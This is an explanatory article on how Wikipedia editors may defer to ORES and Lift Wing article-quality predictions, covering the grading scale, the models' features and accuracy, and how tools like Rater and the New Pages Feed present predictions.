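# Deference to automated article-quality predictions on Wikipedia

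## How Wikipedia articles are graded and what deferring to a prediction means

Volunteers write and grade English Wikipedia's articles. An editor can assign an article one of seven quality classes, from Stub for the barest entries to Featured Article for the best. Since 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs Wikipedia's servers, has offered a machine-learning model that predicts which class an article would receive. Some grading tools show this prediction while the editor is choosing. An editor defers to the model when they record the predicted class but would have chosen a different one from their own reading. Nobody appears to have measured directly how often this happens.

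Suppose an editor opens an ungraded article about a lighthouse. The article has six sections, an information box, two photographs and thirty footnotes. The model predicts a grade of B, and the editor records B. How much readers can learn about the article from that grade depends on how the editor arrived at it.

### The scale

The criteria below and most of the rules on who may assign each class come from Wikipedia's grading scheme. The counts date from August 2025 or later and cover graded pages, so they are not exact counts of articles. Lists have their own classes.

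| Class | What it describes | Who assigns it | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | A very basic description, perhaps little more than a dictionary definition | Any editor | 4,027,279 |
| Start | Some meaningful content, but still quite incomplete and perhaps poorly sourced | Any editor | 2,915,853 |
| C | Substantial, with more than one reliable source, but with important content missing or irrelevant material present | Any editor | 739,830 |
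| B | Mostly complete and free of major problems, but short of Good Article standard | Any editor | 236,446 |
| Good Article | Useful to nearly all readers, with no obvious problems | Generally one independent reviewer, after a nomination | 53,730 |
| A | Well organised and essentially complete | Generally at least two editors in agreement | 2,640 |
| Featured Article | Wikipedia's best writing, presentation and sourcing | Several reviewers, after a nomination | 9,276 |

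About 94 per cent of all graded pages are in the four lowest classes. A single editor can assign any of these classes, even to an article they wrote. Under the scheme, editors should grade boldly and discuss disagreements on the article's talk page.

The rules are stricter above B-class. An assessor (an editor who records a class) cannot record Featured Article on the basis of a prediction, because only the formal review confers that status. A-class ranks above Good Article, but an article can reach it without having been a Good Article, and some groups of editors don't use it. The scale's mixture of grades given by one editor and grades given by formal review has long confused people. *How Wikipedia's 1.0 assessment scale has evolved* (2008), a piece in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, noted frequent confusion between the scale and the two review processes.

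The lighthouse article could be a B or a C. An article is a C if important content is missing, and to see that, an editor has to know or find out what the article should cover. Counting sections and footnotes isn't enough. The boundary has also moved over the years. C-class did not exist until 2008, and an article that barely earns a B today would typically have far more references than a B of 2006. Editors concede in the FAQ of Wikipedia's content assessment guideline, a 2024 version of the same rules, that the ratings are somewhat subjective. An assessor who hesitates between two classes can therefore rely on whatever else is on the screen.

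To record the grade, the editor sets "class=B" in a template on the talk page, and a bot later gathers these tags into logs and statistics. The template's documentation, Wikipedia's *Template:WikiProject BannerShell*, lists fields for such things as whether the article's subject is a living person and how to sort the page, but none for the assessor's reasons or a model's prediction. Assessors also seldom explain their grades in a comment, because, according to the FAQ, there are too many articles. The page history does show which account made the change and when.

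### What the grades are for

Grades have no official standing. Their main users are WikiProjects, groups of editors that each look after a topic such as medicine or astronomy. These groups use grades to decide what to work on next and to see whether their articles are improving. Wikimedia's *Create page assessment interface for CollaborationKit* notes, for instance, that WikiProject Medicine has set goals for bringing articles up to a given level. Grades also help to rank articles for offline releases of Wikipedia, according to Wikipedia's *WikiProject Council/Guide*.

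TeBlunthuis (2021) says that quality grades motivate and coordinate editors' work and make research on article quality possible, but warns that they are likely to lag behind changes in the articles. The model's developers use the recorded grades as training examples.

If the lighthouse article were wrongly graded B, editors looking for weak articles would pass over it, the WikiProject would count the grade as progress, and a researcher would record the grade as data.

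About 570,000 articles had no grade in April 2018. In the newest available count, from August 2025 or later, 316,428 pages had no grade and 8,403,165 had one. The two backlog counts may not cover quite the same pages, so the decline is approximate, and they don't show how many of the new grades came from someone who had read the article. The backlog also understates the remaining work, because an article counts as graded even if it was rated Start years ago and has since tripled in length. The practical argument for using a model is that it can score every revision of every article without waiting for a volunteer.

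### From many grades to one

Until 2023, each WikiProject put its own banner on the talk page with its own grade inside. The lighthouse article might have had a B from the architecture editors and a C from the maritime ones, and the summary statistics used the higher grade. In February 2023, editors agreed to record a single grade in the outer template, the "banner shell", which every project's banner inherits. An article that belongs to no project can also have a grade.

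Projects can still opt out and keep their own criteria, and WikiProject Military history uses its own variation of the scale. When a project's class differs from the shared class, the banner software flags the mismatch for tracking, according to Wikipedia's *Module:Class mask/doc*.

The reform saved much duplicate work, but it also made each grade matter more. When two projects graded the same article separately, a reader had some chance of noticing a discrepancy, though editors may often have copied the grade from one banner to the next. Now a single grade applies to every project that has not opted out, so if an editor takes that grade from the model, all of those projects receive the model's prediction.

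### Two models that share a name

The article-quality model predicts an article's class from its current text, while the damage model predicts whether a single edit harms the article. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) gives an example in which the damage model rates an edit "not damaging" with a confidence of 0.90, and the article-quality model rates the resulting version a Stub with a confidence of 0.91. Both predictions can be right, since an article can still be very poor after a harmless edit. The damage model learns from sample edits that volunteers have labeled as damaging or not, and the article-quality model learns from grades on talk pages. Patrollers use damage predictions to catch vandalism within seconds or minutes, whereas a grade may stand for years. The nearest field evidence on deference at Wikipedia comes from the damage model, and a finding about people who must decide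 quickly whether to undo an edit does not necessarily apply to people choosing between grades B and C.

The article-quality model gives a probability for each of six classes (A-class is not among them), and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. In one of Halfaker and Geiger's examples, Start receives 75 per cent and Stub 16 per cent. The lighthouse article's B label could rest on a much narrower lead. Wikimedia's 2022 *ORES* documentation explains that the model uses structure, such as the number of sections and references and the presence of an information box, and does not evaluate the writing or tone. It adds that the predictions work well in practice because structure tends to go along with good writing. That link may be weakening. Ross's *WikiAnnotate* (2026) still rates the model the best software available for measuring article quality automatically, but points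 out that it cannot tell an experienced editor's work from an AI-generated imitation.

Editors first got access to both models through ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service. When ORES launched, The Register (2015) reported that the plan was to train models on the assessments people were already making of edits and articles. By 2020 the service offered 110 models for 44 languages. In August 2023 Wikimedia's machine learning team announced that it would retire the ageing ORES servers and asked tool makers to move to a newer platform, Lift Wing. The team put a substitute service at the old web address so that existing tools would keep working, and most users were not expected to notice the change.

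The move to Lift Wing changed where the predictions come from but kept the same article-quality model. In its *ORES* migration notes, Wikimedia lists the damage model among those that engineers will keep running but no longer improve, and recommends a newer family called Revert Risk. Lift Wing also has a second way of scoring articles. Isaac, who built it at the Wikimedia Foundation, describes it as a weighted average of a few counts that gives a score between 0 and 1 for any language edition, whereas the older model covered only 12 wikis. Many people still call all of this "ORES", so a claim that editors trust ORES means little unless we know which model's predictions they saw.

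### What counts as deference

Agreement means that the recorded class and the predicted class are the same, for whatever reason. It is the only term in this area that can be read directly from the record. The model predicted B for the lighthouse article and the talk page has B, so they agree. At least three different editors could have produced this agreement.

One editor reads the article through, compares it with the criteria, finds it mostly complete and records B. This is independent judgement, because the editor would have done the same if the model had never existed.

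Another editor reads the article just as carefully and notices that the history stops in 1910, although the lighthouse had keepers until the 1980s. Because important content is missing, the editor judges the article to be a C. But the tool predicts B, and the editor defers to it, recording B on the assumption that a model trained on thousands of articles must be more accurate.

A third editor sees the predicted B, scrolls once to check that the article is reasonably long, and saves that rating. This is unexamined acceptance, which means recording the predicted class without reading the article closely enough to judge its quality, whether or not the class is right.

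Deference and unexamined acceptance overlap and are easily confused. Whether an editor has deferred to a prediction depends on the grade their own reading would have given, while acceptance is unexamined if they never read the article properly.

| | Own reading would give B | Own reading would give C |
|---|---|---|
| Editor reads closely | Independent judgement | Deference |
| Editor does not read closely | Unexamined acceptance only | Unexamined acceptance and deference |

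All four cells leave the same B on the talk page.

An editor's "own reading" has to mean the assessment they would have made without seeing the prediction. An editor who sees a predicted B first may look for reasons the article deserves a B, find them, and sincerely believe the grade is right. If they would have chosen C without the prediction, this is still deference, though they would probably deny it. Asking editors whether they deferred will therefore miss some cases.

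Deference isn't necessarily a mistake, since a hurried assessor who knows nothing about lighthouses may well do worse than the model. But when an assessor copies a B from the prediction, the article gets no second opinion, and anyone who finds the grade on the talk page will still take it for a person's judgment. Deference also fits poorly with the community's stated position. According to Wikipedia's artificial intelligence page, the community prefers human decisions over machine-generated ones until editors understand the implications better.

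Two more terms come from research on people who work with automated systems. Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue in place of seeking and weighing other information. An editor who accepts the predicted B instead of looking at the lighthouse's history shows this bias, and could do so the first time they use the tool. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that is usually right, so it develops only after the system has a track record. An editor who has checked fifty predictions and found nearly all of them sound will probably check the fifty-first less carefully. The two can look the same to an observer, but complacency should grow with experience of a reliable model, while bias need not.

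Either can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong cue. For example, the model predicts B for an article that should be a C, and the editor records B. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the cue did not indicate it. With the damage model, a patroller can undo a good edit because the model flagged it, or let a bad one through because the model did not. Omission is harder to spot in grading because the model always returns a class. It occurs when editors use predictions to choose which articles to recheck, as some WikiProjects have done. Suppose the lighthouse article already has its mistaken B, and an editor is working through a list of articles whose recorded and predicted classes differ. The lighthouse article is not on the list because its two classes match, so the missing seventy years go unnoticed.

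## How the models predict an article's grade, and how often they are right

The article-quality model that gives the lighthouse article a B learned from tens of thousands of grades assigned by editors. From these it learned which counts of headings, footnotes and similar features usually go with each class. In tests with equal numbers of articles from each class, its label matches the editors' grade 55 to 63 per cent of the time. For articles that editors graded B, it matches about 40 per cent of the time.

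### From old grades to a predicted class

The design goes back to *Tell Me More* (2013), in which Warncke-Wang, Cosley and Riedl wanted a model that would also show editors what to fix. Some earlier models had relied on facts such as an article's age or the number of people who had worked on it. The three researchers preferred "actionable" features, which are properties of the text that an editor can change. They used five: length, references relative to length, section headings, links to other articles, and a measure based on images and "information noise". According to GroupLens' *Tell me more*, a summary from the research lab where Warncke-Wang worked, the model picked the right one of seven classes 42.5 per cent of the time and came within one class 76.9 per cent of the time. It did better, at 86 to 87 per cent, when it only had to separate mostly complete articles from the rest.

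In 2015, Warncke-Wang, Ayukaev and colleagues rebuilt the model with far more data in *The Success and Failure of Quality Improvement Projects in Peer Production Communities*. They collected 29,828 graded articles, aiming for 5,000 from each class. They found only 766 A-class articles and dropped that class, so the model predicts only the other six. Where WikiProjects disagreed about an article, they took the highest grade. Taking the majority grade would have changed the grade of only 150 articles.

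Because many grades are out of date, an article's current text could teach the model the wrong lesson. The researchers therefore searched each article's assessment history for the moment when it first held its grade, and used the text as it stood then. From that text they took eleven features:

- the article's length
- the numbers of references, citation templates and other templates
- the numbers of links to other articles and of categories
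- the number of images relative to length
- the numbers of main headings and of lower-level headings
- whether the article has an information box
- the information-noise score

The researchers then trained a random forest, a collection of 501 decision trees, on 80 per cent of the articles and tested it on the rest. Each tree runs a series of checks on an article, such as whether it has more than ten references or an information box, and assigns it a class. The forest then pools the trees' results.

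ORES adopted this design. Halfaker, who led the development of ORES, re-implemented the model with Warncke-Wang and describes it in *Interpolating quality dynamics in Wikipedia and demonstrating the Keilana Effect* (Halfaker, 2017). By then, gradient boosting had replaced the random forest. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the trees before it, and the English model used 700 trees. Its English-specific features include counts of "citation needed" tags and a measure based on the length of word stems, according to the feature names listed on Wikimedia's task tracker.

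During training, the penalty for each article is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded class, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. TeBlunthuis (2021) points out in *Measuring Wikipedia Article Quality in One Dimension* that this penalty ignores the order of the classes. If the recorded class is Good Article and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is the same whether most of the remaining probability went to B or to Stub.

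### Six probabilities behind one label

The predicted class can lead the other five by a wide or very thin margin. The three published examples below include a weighted sum, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Text | Stub | Start | C | B | Good | Featured | Label | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence test text, 2015 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.17 | Stub | 2.40 |
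| Marie Curie, April 2017 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.32 | Good | 3.81 |
| Sample revision on Lift Wing | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Stub | 0.37 |

The top row comes from the software's own documentation, *Wikipedia article quality classification* (Halfaker and Warncke-Wang, 2015). The text being graded has two very short sentences and one reference. "Stub" is obviously correct, but it leads Good Article by only five or six percentage points, and the model gives the two best classes a combined 38 per cent. This is a toy example unlike anything in the training data, so real stubs usually produce a clearer result, like the one in the bottom row. An editor who saw only the word "Stub" could not tell the two cases apart.

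Editors asked for something finer than six labels, and Halfaker responded with the weighted sum. Number the classes from 0 for Stub to 5 for Featured Article, multiply each probability by its number, and add up the results:

0 × 0.27 + 1 × 0.14 + 2 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.22 + 5 × 0.17 ≈ 2.4

A score of 2 corresponds to C and a score of 3 to B, so the two-sentence text scores between C and B, which is far too high, even though its predicted label is correct. The score is more helpful for Marie Curie. "Good Article" is less than two percentage points more probable than "Featured Article", but B and C together have a third of the probability, so the article's score of 3.81 is just below Good.

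The weighted sum is most useful for following an article over time. Editors had graded the article on biology only three times, but the model could score it every month. *Monthly Wikipedia article quality predictions* (Halfaker and Sarabadani, 2019) gives both the label and the weighted sum for every article each month, and researchers have used such scores as data.

### Testing whether the classes are evenly spaced

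Halfaker numbered the grades on the assumption that they are equally far apart. Going from Stub to Start adds one point, and so does going from Good Article to Featured Article, though an experienced Wikipedian told TeBlunthuis that writing a Featured Article can take three to six months of full-time work. Halfaker stated the assumption but supported the sum mainly with spot checks and reports from users.

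TeBlunthuis tested it. The sample held nearly 5,000 articles from each class, taken from a March 2020 copy of English Wikipedia, with the ORES probabilities for the versions that editors had graded. TeBlunthuis set 2,000 articles aside for evaluation and used the others to fit an ordinal regression, a method that predicts ordered categories without assuming how far apart they are. The regression combines an article's ORES probabilities into a single score, φ, and estimates a threshold, α, at the upper edge of each class k:

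log [ P(grade is k or lower) / P(grade is higher than k) ] = α<sub>k</sub> − φ

When an article's score equals a threshold, its grade is equally likely to fall above or below that threshold. The gap between neighbouring thresholds is the width of a class, so the gaps would be equal if the classes were evenly spaced.

The quality classes take up unequal shares of the scale. When each class is weighted equally, Featured Articles take up 27 per cent and C-class articles 14 per cent. The imbalance grows when the sample is weighted to match the real mix of graded articles, in which stubs dominate. Stubs then take up 39 per cent, and C-class is so narrow that the regression almost never predicts it.

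The weighted sum and TeBlunthuis's scores are highly correlated (about 0.98), so earlier studies that used the sum are unlikely to be badly wrong. The two methods differ more in how they rank articles, mainly in the middle of the scale. TeBlunthuis also cautions against treating the widths as measures of effort, since they depend on how well the ORES probabilities separate the classes. ORES separates C from B poorly, and a better model might place them further apart.

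### How often the prediction matches the grade

In all these tests, "accuracy" means agreement with a grade that an editor recorded. The table gives the main results for English Wikipedia. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Wikipedia Articles for Content Quality Assessment across Languages* (Das, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the last test, which used ORES as a baseline for a newer model.

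| Model and test | Exact match | Within one class |
|---|---|---|
| Five-feature model, seven classes, 2013 | 42.5% | 76.9% |
| Random forest, 5,880 test articles, 2015 | 58.9% | 89.5% |
| ORES, about 29,400 articles, 2017 | 62.9% | 90.7% |
| ORES, March 2020 sample, classes weighted equally | 55% | 86% |
| ORES, March 2020 sample, weighted to all graded articles | 65% | 94% |
| ORES, 12,640 articles, 2024 | 58.6% | 89.9% |

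Random guessing among six equally common classes would give 17 per cent exact matches and 44 per cent within one class, so the model clearly does better than chance. The drop from 62.9 to 55 per cent may mean the model was becoming outdated, but the samples differ too much to be sure, and the 2024 figure is higher again.

The 65 per cent figure for all graded articles is the easiest to misread, although it looks the most realistic, because Stubs made up 70 per cent of the graded articles in TeBlunthuis's counts. A program that called every article a Stub would have matched the recorded grade more often than ORES did, even though it could not tell one grade from another. Halfaker's 2017 test gives the accuracy within each class, which is more informative.

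| Grade recorded by editors | Exact match | Within one class | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | 85.5% | 99.2% | Start (14%) |
| Start | 64.3% | 91.5% | C (15%) |
| C | 48.9% | 86.1% | B (20%) |
| B | 40.3% | 79.8% | C (25%) |
| Good Article | 62.7% | 93.3% | Featured Article (25%) |
| Featured Article | 77.4% | 94.4% | Good Article (17%) |

The model is most accurate at the two ends of the scale and least accurate in the middle. Confusing Good with Featured does little harm, since an assessor can't award either grade on the strength of a prediction. A single editor can choose between C and B alone, so errors there matter more. An accuracy of 90 per cent "within one class" is little help to an editor deciding between two neighbouring classes.

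An assessor who sees that the model has labelled the lighthouse article B may want to know how likely it is that an editor would have given it the same grade. In Halfaker's test set the probability is 52 per cent, but that set contains roughly as many B articles as Start articles. In March 2020 Wikipedia had about eight Start articles for every B. Applying Halfaker's error rates to TeBlunthuis's counts gives a rough estimate for all graded articles. Of those the model labels B, only about 29 per cent would hold a B, 41 per cent a Start and 26 per cent a C. An editor can often rule out Stub and Start quickly, but even then the chances would be only about 52 per cent for B and 46 per cent for C.

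The same problem affects the probabilities, because ORES learned from a collection with equal numbers of articles in each class. TeBlunthuis shows that its percentages are correct only for a collection like that. For the two-sentence text, correcting for the real mix of articles raises the chance of Stub from 27 to about 83 per cent and cuts the chance of Featured Article from 17 to about 0.1 per cent. TeBlunthuis's regression, when weighted in this way, matched 76 per cent of grades across all graded articles, compared with 65 per cent for the ORES label.

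A mismatch between the model's prediction and an editor's grade doesn't always mean the model was wrong. In 2015 Warncke-Wang and colleagues compared predictions with new grades for articles that had just been through an improvement project, allowing only minor edits in between. The model matched 65 per cent of grades in an editing contest for experienced Wikipedians but only 37 per cent in a programme for students, where it often predicted one class higher than the editors' grade. An expert Wikipedia contributor inspected a sample of 23 student articles graded Start, a class for articles that lack adequate reliable sources. Twenty of them appeared to have several such sources, which suggests that their grades were too low. However, the sample is small, and editors often disagree about grades.

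### What the counts leave out

Wikipedia's criteria for a B, as they stood in 2017, show how much of an assessor's job the features cover.

| A B-class article should | The model counts | The model cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Cite reliable sources for contentious material | References and citation templates | Whether a source is reliable or supports the sentence |
| Cover the topic without obvious omissions or inaccuracies | Length and links | A missing period of history, or a false date |
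| Have a clear structure | Headings | Whether the sections suit the subject |
| Be reasonably well written | Almost nothing | Clumsy, confusing or ungrammatical prose |
| Include useful illustrations and other material | Images and the information box | Whether the pictures are relevant |
| Be understandable to a broad audience | Almost nothing | Unexplained technical terms |

Neither column of features includes a measure of neutrality, one of Wikipedia's core policies. If somebody rewrote the lighthouse article as an advertisement for the lighthouse's hotel but kept the same length, headings and footnotes, the prediction would hardly change.

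Length alone predicts an article's grade fairly well, as Warncke-Wang notes in a 2016 dissertation reviewing earlier research. But the link between structure and good writing depends on the habits of each community of editors. GroupLens reports that the 2013 team's model failed on the Norwegian and Swedish Wikipedias because editors there use footnotes much less than editors of the English edition do.

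Vandals could in principle raise an article's score by adding headings and image links. Halfaker expected this to be a problem and planned to score articles only at long intervals, to give other editors time to repair the damage. But users reported that vandalism generally left the score unchanged or lowered it. This is reassuring about crude damage, but it is little evidence of how the models score a well-formatted article whose contents are wrong.

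The model can also learn the assessors' prejudices. TeBlunthuis cites documented discrimination on English Wikipedia against biographies of women and indigenous knowledge. At the time, nobody had shown that this discrimination affects quality grades, but if it does, a model trained on those grades will almost certainly reproduce it.

Wikimedia has begun to build separate models for some of what the counts don't measure. Wikimedia Enterprise's *2025 Year in Review* describes two that the commercial data service added that year. "Reference Need" estimates whether a passage lacks a citation it needs, and "Reference Risk" is designed to detect signs that an article's existing sources are unreliable. Either could help an assessor more directly than a letter grade because it identifies something the assessor can check.

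### The language-agnostic model

The ORES design needs a large supply of local grades, which most language editions don't have. The language-agnostic model, Isaac's alternative for all editions, replaces the trees with a short formula, which Das and colleagues set out in full. It uses six features:

| Feature | Weight | Minimum standard for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.395 | 10,000 characters |
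| References, relative to length | 0.181 | About two per section |
| Headings, relative to length | 0.123 | One at 100 characters, two at 400, and so on |
| Links, relative to length | 0.115 | About one per sentence |
| Images and other media | 0.114 | Two |
| Categories | 0.070 | Five |

For each feature, the model divides the article's value by the value at the 95th percentile for that language edition, or by the minimum standard if that is higher, and caps the result at 1. "Relative to length" means relative to the square root of the number of characters, so an article twice as long doesn't need twice as many headings.

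Suppose the lighthouse article, with its six headings, thirty footnotes and two photographs, also has 10,000 characters, 49 links and four categories. Under the minimum standards, it gets full marks for length, references and media, 0.6 for headings, 0.7 for links and 0.8 for categories. The weighted total is 0.90 out of 1. English Wikipedia's own standards may be stricter, so the real score could be lower. Anyone can follow the arithmetic and see that more headings or links would raise the score, and that adding the missing seventy years would raise it only by increasing the counts.

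Choosing the formula takes some judgement. According to *Prioritization of Wikipedia Articles/Language-Agnostic Quality*, Wikimedia's research page on the project, an earlier version gave references almost half the weight and length about a quarter. If every feature were relative to length, according to the page, a well-cited stub with a picture could score as highly as a Featured Article. Isaac meant the earlier version to set a minimum standard for a high-quality article, such as ten references, but because of a bug, the code for bulk predictions treated that figure as a maximum. This inflated the scores of articles on the larger Wikipedias until Isaac found the mistake.

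Das and colleagues tested the formula on 12,640 English and 12,864 French articles, with equal numbers from each class. They compared it with ORES and with a random forest that used the same six features.

| Model | English: exact | English: within one | French: exact | French: within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-agnostic formula | 40.9% | 82.4% | 40.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest, same six features | 51.7% | 85.2% | 51.6% | 83.8% |
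| ORES | 58.6% | 89.9% | 50.9% | 83.0% |

The formula predicts the exact class much less often than ORES in English, partly because of how the researchers turned scores into classes. They set the upper limit of each class at the median score of its articles, so about half the articles in every class except the highest will score too high for their own class, however good the formula is. The random forest avoids this problem and scores eleven points higher with the same features. In French, the random forest does about as well as ORES, so ORES's extra language-specific features seem to help mainly in English.

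The documentation for mediawiki_client's *Wiki.LiftWing*, a software library that queries Lift Wing, gives sample output from both models, which Lift Wing still offers in 2026. The language-agnostic model returns a single number, such as 0.104. This avoids the false precision of a letter grade, but unlike the older model's six probabilities, it doesn't show whether the article nearly got a different grade. In 2024 Wikimedia also began testing a version that takes the same six counts from the finished web page instead of the article's source code.

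The older model still runs, but Ecosyste.ms' *Wikipedia article quality classification*, a copy of the software's notes, warns that nobody maintains the code and advises users to watch for predictions getting worse.

### Language models as graders

A large language model can read the article's prose, so it could in principle judge much of what the counts miss. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), a test of AI agents that write Wikipedia-style articles, uses one as a judge. Its 39 criteria come from the Good Article rules and related guidelines, and cover writing, breadth and neutrality. The judge receives the original Wikipedia article, the AI-written one and a group of these criteria, and decides which article does better. The test uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since overtaken by newer models, because its verdicts agreed best with human evaluators' verdicts. A separate part of the test checks the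 AI-written article's facts against Wikipedia and against the sources the AI-written article cites.

Choosing the better of two articles is easier than deciding whether one article is a C or a B, so this agreement is not a substitute for the accuracy figures above. Testing how well a language model grades articles would require careful grades for comparison. The grades on talk pages are a weak standard because they reduce all of an article's strengths and faults to one class.

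Ross and a team of researchers are collecting better assessments of article quality through WikiAnnotate. They pay editors with at least 1,000 edits $21 for each batch of five articles, and expect a batch to take 30 to 60 minutes. The editors assess separate aspects of quality, including faults common in AI-written text, and the team plans to use the results to build graders based on language models. Ross particularly wants to catch articles that misrepresent their sources, an error AI systems often make and human readers find hard to notice. At six to twelve minutes per article, the editors may not have time to check many sources.

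## How predictions reach editors through tools and bots

After the model labels the lighthouse article B, the software between the model and the editor determines what happens to the label. One tool displays it in a list, another can enter it in the grading form, and a bot can save it as the article's grade without anybody choosing it. Halfaker and Geiger explain that ORES was deliberately designed to leave this decision to the people who build the tools. They also cite research arguing that studying how a model works is not enough, because the way a tool presents predictions shapes the work people do with them.

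Volunteers write many of these tools. They can publish a script for other editors to install without asking the Wikimedia Foundation, but a fully automated bot on English Wikipedia needs formal approval. A bot that saves a predicted B rating therefore faces much more scrutiny than a script that fills in the same rating for an editor to save.

| How the prediction arrives | Example | If the editor does nothing | To record a different class |
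|---|---|---|---|
| The tool shows it | New Pages Feed | The article gets no grade | Grade the article in the usual way |
| The tool prefills it | Rater, with the autofill option on | The article gets no grade until the editor saves the form | Change the class, then save |
| A bot writes it | AutoAssessBot, as proposed in 2018 | The bot's grade stays | Notice the grade, then edit the talk page |

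### Tools that only show a prediction

The New Pages Feed lists recently created articles for patrollers, the volunteers who check them. The feed's source code, published on Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*, shows that each entry can include a predicted class, from Stub to Featured Article, and a warning of spam, vandalism or an attack page. The warnings come from a third model, the draft-quality model, which classifies whole new pages, while the damage model evaluates single edits.

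The feed shows a warning only if the draft-quality model detects a problem, but it shows the predicted class whether the article is good or bad. A note appears while the score is pending. Patrollers who use the feed therefore see a quality label on nearly every new article, usually before anyone has graded it.

The feed picks that label by storing a single number for each article and looking up which class has a range that includes it, so the label isn't always the predicted class, the one with the highest probability. The number is probably a version of the weighted sum. If so, the two-sentence test text from the previous section, whose most probable class is Stub but whose weighted sum is 2.4, could appear in the feed as a C. Two editors could then follow "the ORES prediction" for the same text and give it different grades.

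The feed's code reads the scores and displays them but doesn't set a class on the talk page, so a patroller who thinks the label is wrong can simply ignore it. The label could still influence a patroller who goes on to grade the article. The feed uses the score for the latest version, but a new article can change a lot in an hour, so the label a patroller remembers may already be out of date.

Predictions in the feed also reach only the patrollers who use it. In *Display ORES draftquality model prediction in PageCuration feed*, Halfaker (posting as Halfak, 2017) proposed adding the draft-quality warnings. One editor replied that most patrollers were reluctant to use the feed because it lacked features they had in Twinkle, an older editing tool. The editor welcomed help from AI but wanted it to assist people's work on new pages, not replace it. Developers closed the request as completed in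 October 2018.

SuggestBot uses predictions earlier, when editors are deciding what to work on. It sends them articles that need improvement in subjects they know about. A poor suggestion wastes a minute or two of an editor's time, but it is harder to notice an article that was never suggested. If the model overrates the lighthouse article, SuggestBot is less likely to send it to the maritime editor who would have spotted the missing seventy years. Halfaker and Geiger think such recommendations could help fill gaps in Wikipedia's coverage, but warn that they could also reinforce existing biases.

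Wiki Education, an organisation that helps university teachers set Wikipedia writing as coursework, has a tool that uses the article-quality model to show students which addition would most raise their article's predicted class. Ross says the organisation's student programme supports hundreds of courses and thousands of students every term, so the tool could reach many new editors.

The language-agnostic formula illustrates the principle, although this tool uses a different model. By the minimum standards in the previous section, the lighthouse article has six of the ten headings it needs for full marks, 49 of 70 links and four of five categories. One more heading would add about 0.012 to its score, one more link less than 0.002 and one more category 0.014. Adding a category would therefore raise the score most, but it takes only a few seconds and gives readers no new information about the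 lighthouse. An experienced editor would instead tell the student to find out what happened after 1910.

A student who follows such advice relies on the features the model uses to predict quality, but isn't deferring in the sense used here because they don't record a grade. Those features also matter when people edit to raise the score.

Wiki Education's software also scans larger edits with Pangram, a service that detects AI-written text. According to Ross, students take its warnings as accusations of cheating and become defensive, and the warnings don't explain what the AI did badly. Advice to add references is less insulting and easier to act on, so students may accept it more readily, but no study seems to have compared the two.

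### Rater and the filled-in form

Rater is the tool most directly involved in deference, because it can put the prediction into the form where the editor records a grade. Wikipedia's content assessment guideline lists it as an example of a tool that offers ORES or Lift Wing predictions, and a mid-2025 copy of Wikipedia's grading scheme still does.

Rater is a script that editors have to install for themselves by adding a line of code to a personal settings page. An assessor can then open it from the article or from its talk page, and a window appears with the article's WikiProject banners and their settings. Wikipedia's page on the script lists preferences that determine how much of the form is already complete:

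- fill in the class from the article's other banners
- fill in the class from the ORES prediction
- fill in "low" for importance, a separate rating of how much the topic matters to a project
- start Rater automatically, in parts of Wikipedia that the editor chooses

With the ORES option off, the assessor of the lighthouse article can see that the model predicts B but still has to select a class, and selecting B takes no more effort than selecting C. With the option on, B is already selected in the form. An assessor who agrees can save it, and one who prefers C has to change it first.

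Changing a prefilled class takes only a click or two more than accepting it, which would hardly deter an editor who had read the article and decided it was C-class. But prefilling lets an editor save a class without having to choose one, which removes an occasion to think about it. People also tend to stick with defaults for psychological reasons, not only to save clicks.

Reading an article takes much longer than accepting its predicted grade. An ordinary grade doesn't require the six to twelve minutes that a WikiAnnotate assessment takes, but even three minutes is far longer than the few seconds needed to save a completed form. An assessor working through fifty articles could accept the predictions in a few minutes, or spend two and a half hours reading each article for three minutes. Disagreeing with the model takes little effort for someone who has already read the article, but for anyone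 else, most of the effort is in finding out whether they disagree.

An editor who opens Rater from the talk page sees the banners and the prediction but not the article, and so can rate the article without reading it. Editors are asked on Rater's page to check that their edits have come out as expected, but they can do this by confirming that a B rating was saved correctly.

Filling in the class from other banners carries a different risk, because the grade already on the talk page may itself have come from a prediction. An editor who would have questioned a B with "ORES" beside it may trust the same B when it seems to come from another assessor. The shared grade introduced in 2023 has made this copying less necessary.

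Rater sometimes predicts a class that an assessor isn't allowed to assign. In 2018 an editor reported that it was predicting Good Article and Featured Article for C-class articles. An assessor who sees "Featured Article" has to choose a lower class, and might settle on B when they would otherwise have picked C. The prediction would then have raised the grade, but anyone measuring deference by counting matches between predicted and recorded classes would mistake this for independent judgement.

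Individual editors control whether the ORES option is on, which matters a great deal. Evad37, the volunteer who wrote the script, also has control, because the script's initial settings apply to everyone who never opens the preferences. Halfaker and Geiger argue more generally that people with the skill and free time to write Wikipedia's tools have held a lot of power over which kinds of work those tools support.

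### Bots that write the grade

Bots already set classes on talk pages. According to the content assessment guideline, some of them base the class on other tags on the page or on values that editors have selected, so they copy or combine existing decisions. A bot that writes the model's prediction adds a new one, and the article can then have a grade without anyone having looked at it.

AutoAssessBot, a bot proposed in 2018, would have used a model's predictions to grade the backlog of ungraded articles. It would have given no grade above C, even if the model predicted a higher one, and would not have graded articles that a person had already graded. A code would have shown whether each of the bot's grades was unreviewed, approved by an editor, or overridden by an editor.

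The cap would have reduced accuracy only slightly. By the rough estimate in the previous section, if a bot recorded B for 100 articles that the model labels B, it would be right about 29 times and would place 41 Start articles two classes too high. If it recorded C instead, it would be right about 26 times and would place those 41 articles only one class too high, but the 29 real Bs would be one class too low until somebody corrected them. The estimate comes from articles that editors had already graded, and the ungraded ones may have been different, probably shorter.

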